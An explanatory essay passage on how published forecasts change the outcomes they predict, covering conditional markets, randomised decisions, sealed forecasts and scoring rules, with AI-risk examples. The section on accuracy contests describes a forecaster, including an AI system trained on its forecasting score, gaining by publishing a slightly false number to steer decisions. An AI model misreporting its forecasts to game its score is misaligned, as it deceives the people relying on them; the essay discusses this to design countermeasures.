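Prediction markets have the same problem. In a conditional market, a share might cost 12 cents and pay $1 if the event happens, but buyers get their 12 cents back if the condition isn't met. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed choosing policies by such markets, a system called futarchy. Dynomight points out in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that even a perfect conditional market would show how likely the event is once people learn that the condition holds, not how likely it becomes if someone brings the condition about. *Prediction Markets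 are Confounded* gives an example in which the market makes a nuclear attack on the United States look more likely if Hillary Clinton wins the presidency, even though the election has no effect on the attack. Both depend on whether Kim Jong-Un still leads North Korea.

Confounding also means that publishing conditional forecasts can change which numbers are correct. If companies read the two forecasts and began to pause in only 40% of the cases where danger is evident, the correct numbers would become 6.8% with a pause and 3.6% without. Conditional forecasts avoid this problem only if they affect the outcome solely through the stated action and nothing else influences both the action and the outcome.

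### Conditioning on the evidence, or tossing a coin

One remedy is to ask for forecasts with and without a pause for each possible test result. If tests show a clear danger, the forecast probability of a catastrophe is 10% with a pause and 20% without one. If the results are less worrying, the probabilities are 0.5% and 1%. In both cases the pause halves the risk, and the forecasts don't change when companies become more or less willing to pause.

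This works only if the question includes everything important that the decision makers know. Suppose half of the evident dangers are severe, with a 30% risk if there is no pause, and half are moderate, with a 10% risk. A pause still halves the risk in both cases. Only the company can tell which kind of danger it faces, and it pauses in every severe case and 60% of the moderate ones. Given an evident danger, the correct forecasts are about 11% with a pause and 10% without, so the pause again looks slightly harmful.

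The other remedy is to make some decisions at random. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson replies to Dynomight that prices conditional on random decisions solve the problem. If the decision maker flips a coin to choose whether to pause, a pause reveals nothing about the danger, and the correct forecasts are 2.4% with a pause and 4.8% without. A decision maker could announce that 5% of cases will be decided by coin flip and ask for forecasts that apply only to those cases.

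Nobody should decide at random whether to pause a system that has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. Randomising is more acceptable for small, frequent decisions, such as which of several similar models gets an extra week of testing. Even then, checking the forecasts is slow, because it would usually take over 900 randomised cases in each group to show that a risk had fallen from 4.8% to 2.4%. If decisions are rarely made at random, traders also get their money back nearly every time, so they have little reason to research the question.

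### Can a model do this, and will anyone stop it?

Splitting a question can separate what forecasts hardly affect from what they affect strongly. Take the question "Will an attack run by AI cut off electricity to a million people for a day before the end of 2028?" A forecaster might divide it as follows, again with invented numbers:

- There is a 60% chance that some AI model will carry out such an attack on a realistic replica of a power grid by then.
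- If one does, there is a 5% chance that someone uses AI to attack a real grid and nobody stops it in time.

Leaving aside attacks by weaker models, the overall risk is 0.6 × 0.05, or 3%. Suppose that publishing this forecast leads grid operators to improve their defences, which cuts the 5% to 2%. The overall risk falls to 1.2%, but the 60% hardly changes. A test on the replica can settle the first part whether or not anyone attacks a real grid, so the forecaster can build a track record on it. That record is little help in judging forecasts of the second part, which may be harder.

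Operators can also use the split to choose a better trigger for action. If they act when the forecast of an attack reaches a set level, they may make every possible forecast wrong, like the regulator in the earlier example. They could instead act when a model passes the replica test. The forecaster can account for that response because the forecast has almost no effect on whether the model passes. Sarma and colleagues similarly separate what AI can do, how widely people use it and how it changes society. They recommend basing security measures mainly on demonstrated capabilities, but say help for workers can wait for measurable effects on jobs if governments set up the programmes beforehand.

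When a question is split into two parts, their errors multiply, so if each estimate is double what it should be, the answer is four times what it should be. The second part is also a conditional forecast, which can be confounded. For example, if AI learns to attack power grids early, defenders may also have unusually good AI.

Splitting a question into parts can show where forecasters disagree. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey, run with the Forecasting Research Institute, of eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters. The median expert gave a 20% chance that AI progress would at least triple in speed before 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%. When asked to assume that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the experts gave 20.5% and the superforecasters gave 18%. Most of their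 disagreement about speed was therefore about whether AI would reach that level.

They disagreed far more about what would follow. The survey asked about four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of Covid-19 and a doubling of the world's energy use within a year. The median expert put the probability of each above 18%, and the median superforecaster put each below 0.5%. Assuming that progress had tripled in speed raised both groups' estimates but didn't close the gap. The superforecasters' reasons included physical barriers and human intervention, so part of the dispute was about how people would respond, which more tests of AI can't settle. The exact numbers mean little because the survey had only 18 participants, some of whose estimates differed by factors of a thousand or more.

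### Sealed and delayed forecasts

A forecaster can avoid any reaction by giving a sealed copy of the forecast to a lawyer, or by publishing only a digital fingerprint of the text, which later proves that nobody has altered it. After the event, the forecaster reveals the forecast and scores it like a weather forecast.

Sealing a forecast harms the people it could have helped. Suppose 100 AI systems each have a 60% chance of causing a serious accident, and a regulator who reads a warning about a system cuts its risk to 10%. Sealing all 100 warnings would raise the expected number of accidents from 10 to 60.

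One compromise is to seal a random tenth of the forecasts. The forecaster states how likely an accident is if nobody reads the forecast, without knowing which forecasts will stay sealed, and is scored only on those. The forecaster then scores best by honestly reporting 60% for every system, and the regulator can act on the 90 published warnings. Oesterheld and colleagues mention related proposals in which AI forecasters would predict a world that their answers can't influence. Sealing the forecasts still leads to five extra accidents on average, and few regulators could defend withholding a warning they had already paid for.

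A delayed forecast can still be useful, because some readers need to prepare for an outcome they can't change. A hospital that learns of a wave of infections two weeks ahead can arrange more beds, even if it's too late for new restrictions to prevent the wave. Forecasters could likewise hold back a prediction about an AI product until its release date is nearly fixed and still give customers some time to get ready. But a delay long enough to stop the forecast from affecting the outcome also removes any chance that the forecast will help prevent it, so delay is a poor choice for warnings of disaster.

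### Predicting the reaction

A forecaster with data on many similar cases can estimate the reaction to a forecast. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) treats the published forecast as one of the causes of the outcome. The method trains a second model to predict the outcome from the facts of each case and the forecast people saw. That model can then estimate what would happen under a different forecast. This requires a record of past forecasts, which many organisations don't keep.

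Even a complete record of forecasts and outcomes may not show how much the forecasts changed the outcomes. Suppose a forecaster tells hospitals how likely they are to suffer a cyberattack, and always adds 10 percentage points for each unrepaired flaw. In the records, the attack rate rises by 6 points per flaw. Perhaps each flaw adds 6 points and the warnings have no effect. Or perhaps each flaw adds 11 points and the 10-point warning removes 5 because hospitals become more careful, which is a feedback strength of −0.5. Both explanations fit the records, but they lead to different predictions for a new forecaster who adds only 5 points per flaw. The attack rate would rise by 6 points per flaw under the first explanation and by 8.5 under the second.

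Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found three situations in which the data can separate the two explanations.

- The forecasts contain some randomness. If the forecaster adds or subtracts 5 points at random, and feedback strength is −0.5, hospitals with the higher number will suffer 5 points fewer attacks.
- The forecasting formula is more complicated than the real causes. Its quirks then give different forecasts to hospitals whose risks are related in a simple way, and the differences in outcome reveal the effect of the forecasts.
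- The forecasts come in a few categories. If the forecaster labels every hospital above 50% "high risk", hospitals at 49% and 51% are nearly identical except for the label.

Each method has a drawback. To show that random warnings had cut attacks from 30% to 25%, the forecaster would usually need about 1,250 hospitals in each group, and would have to give them all numbers that were deliberately a little wrong. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that regulation would prevent lenders from assigning interest rates at random to learn how borrowers react. Complicated formulas help only if the forecaster is right about the general form of the real relationship. The comparison at a cut-off shows the effect only near 50%, and applying it elsewhere means assuming that the label affects every hospital equally.

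Including the old forecast improved predictions under a new forecasting system when one of the three conditions held, and made them worse when none did, in tests on US census data with simulated reactions. The method also assumes that each forecast affects only the case it describes, an assumption that fails if a warning to one hospital sends the attackers to another.

Forecasts of software flaws seem the most promising use in AI risk, because there are thousands of them and many organisations repair any flaw that scores above a fixed threshold. A treaty or a global catastrophe has only one public forecast and one outcome, so a forecaster has to rely on the rough, reader-by-reader estimate of feedback strength described earlier.

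### How an accuracy contest can reward steering

All these methods assume that the forecaster is trying to be right about the world. But as the accident example showed, an influential forecaster can sometimes score better by publishing a slightly false number. Conditional forecasts don't remove this temptation and may make it harder to detect.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* adapts an example in which a funder supports whichever of two projects has the better forecast. Project A would have a 50% chance of success, and project B a 25% chance. If the forecaster is honest, the funder chooses A, and the expected Brier score is 0.25. If the forecaster gives A only 20%, the funder chooses B, and the expected score improves to 0.19.

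The forecaster's number for B is exactly right, and nobody will ever learn that the forecaster lied about A. But the forecaster has steered the funder towards the project whose result is easier to predict, which halved the funder's chance of success.

Changing the scoring rule helps only a little. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* constructed rules that remove the incentive to manipulate a yes-or-no outcome in its model. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, if the feedback strength has a known limit, some rule can keep the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to the true probability. The rule in their proof is hardly practical. To keep the gap below about 0.7 percentage points when the feedback strength may reach 0.5, it makes accuracy near 67% count about 360 times as much as accuracy near 50%.

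For questions with three or more outcomes, they proved that no scoring rule can make the gap arbitrarily small. In their simulations with five outcomes, the forecasts that scored best under the ordinary rule were often substantially wrong.

A better approach is to reward forecasters partly for the result of the decision. Suppose the forecaster in the funding example earns 1 point if the chosen project succeeds, plus an accuracy bonus of 0.2 × (1 − Brier score). An honest forecaster now earns 0.65 points on average, and one who lies about project A earns 0.41. The bonus has to be smaller than the difference between the projects' chances of success, here 0.25, or forecasters could again gain by steering the decision, so the funder needs some idea of that difference in advance.

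Funders can also occasionally choose an option at random, so that forecasts for unpopular options get tested, and give those rare tests extra weight. Or they can reward forecasters for beating each other, since a forecaster gains little by steering everyone towards an easier question if rivals benefit equally.

Most human forecasters have too little influence for this to matter much. The risk is greater for an AI system that developers train on its forecasting score and that millions of people consult. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest training such a system to match the outcomes that followed its earlier forecasts, treating those outcomes as fixed, instead of letting it search for the forecast that would bring about the best score. This training doesn't favor one self-consistent forecast over another, so someone still has to check that the forecast the system settles on leads to a good outcome.

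### Scenarios or probabilities?

Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use forecasts of powerful AI as scenarios to prepare for, rather than as precise estimates to build policy around. They argue that military planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. They also point out that knowing an event has a 20% chance of happening does little to help officials judge whether a given policy would change that chance. This approach suits reflexive questions, because a plan that covers several futures doesn't fail when people react to the forecast and the probabilities shift.

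The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research identified the first superforecasters, argues for giving forecasts as numbers. He complains that experts prefer phrases such as "a distinct possibility", which can mean anything from 20% to 80% (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026). Well-known experts have little to gain from a number that might prove wrong. A scenario protects its writer even more, since the writer can always say it was never a prediction.

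Budget decisions also require numerical probabilities. Like the property owner in the earlier example, a government deciding whether to spend $100 million to prevent $10 billion of damage needs to know whether the probability of that damage is above a threshold, in this case 1%. The phrase "plausible and serious" is too vague for this decision because it could mean 0.2% or 5%.

The two positions are closer than they sound. Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to answer conditional questions about how the future changes under different policies, and Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute told the same Harvard panel that researchers should start with the questions policymakers have. The Covid-19 hub shows how to combine the approaches. It gave numerical ranges within each scenario without estimating how likely the scenario was, and people could later score many of those ranges.

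For AI, forecasters could do the same with one addition. For each state of the evidence, they could estimate the risk with and without a particular safety measure, as precisely as they can justify. They could then add a range for how likely governments are to adopt the measure, which can be rough because it is the estimate most likely to change once officials read the risk estimates.
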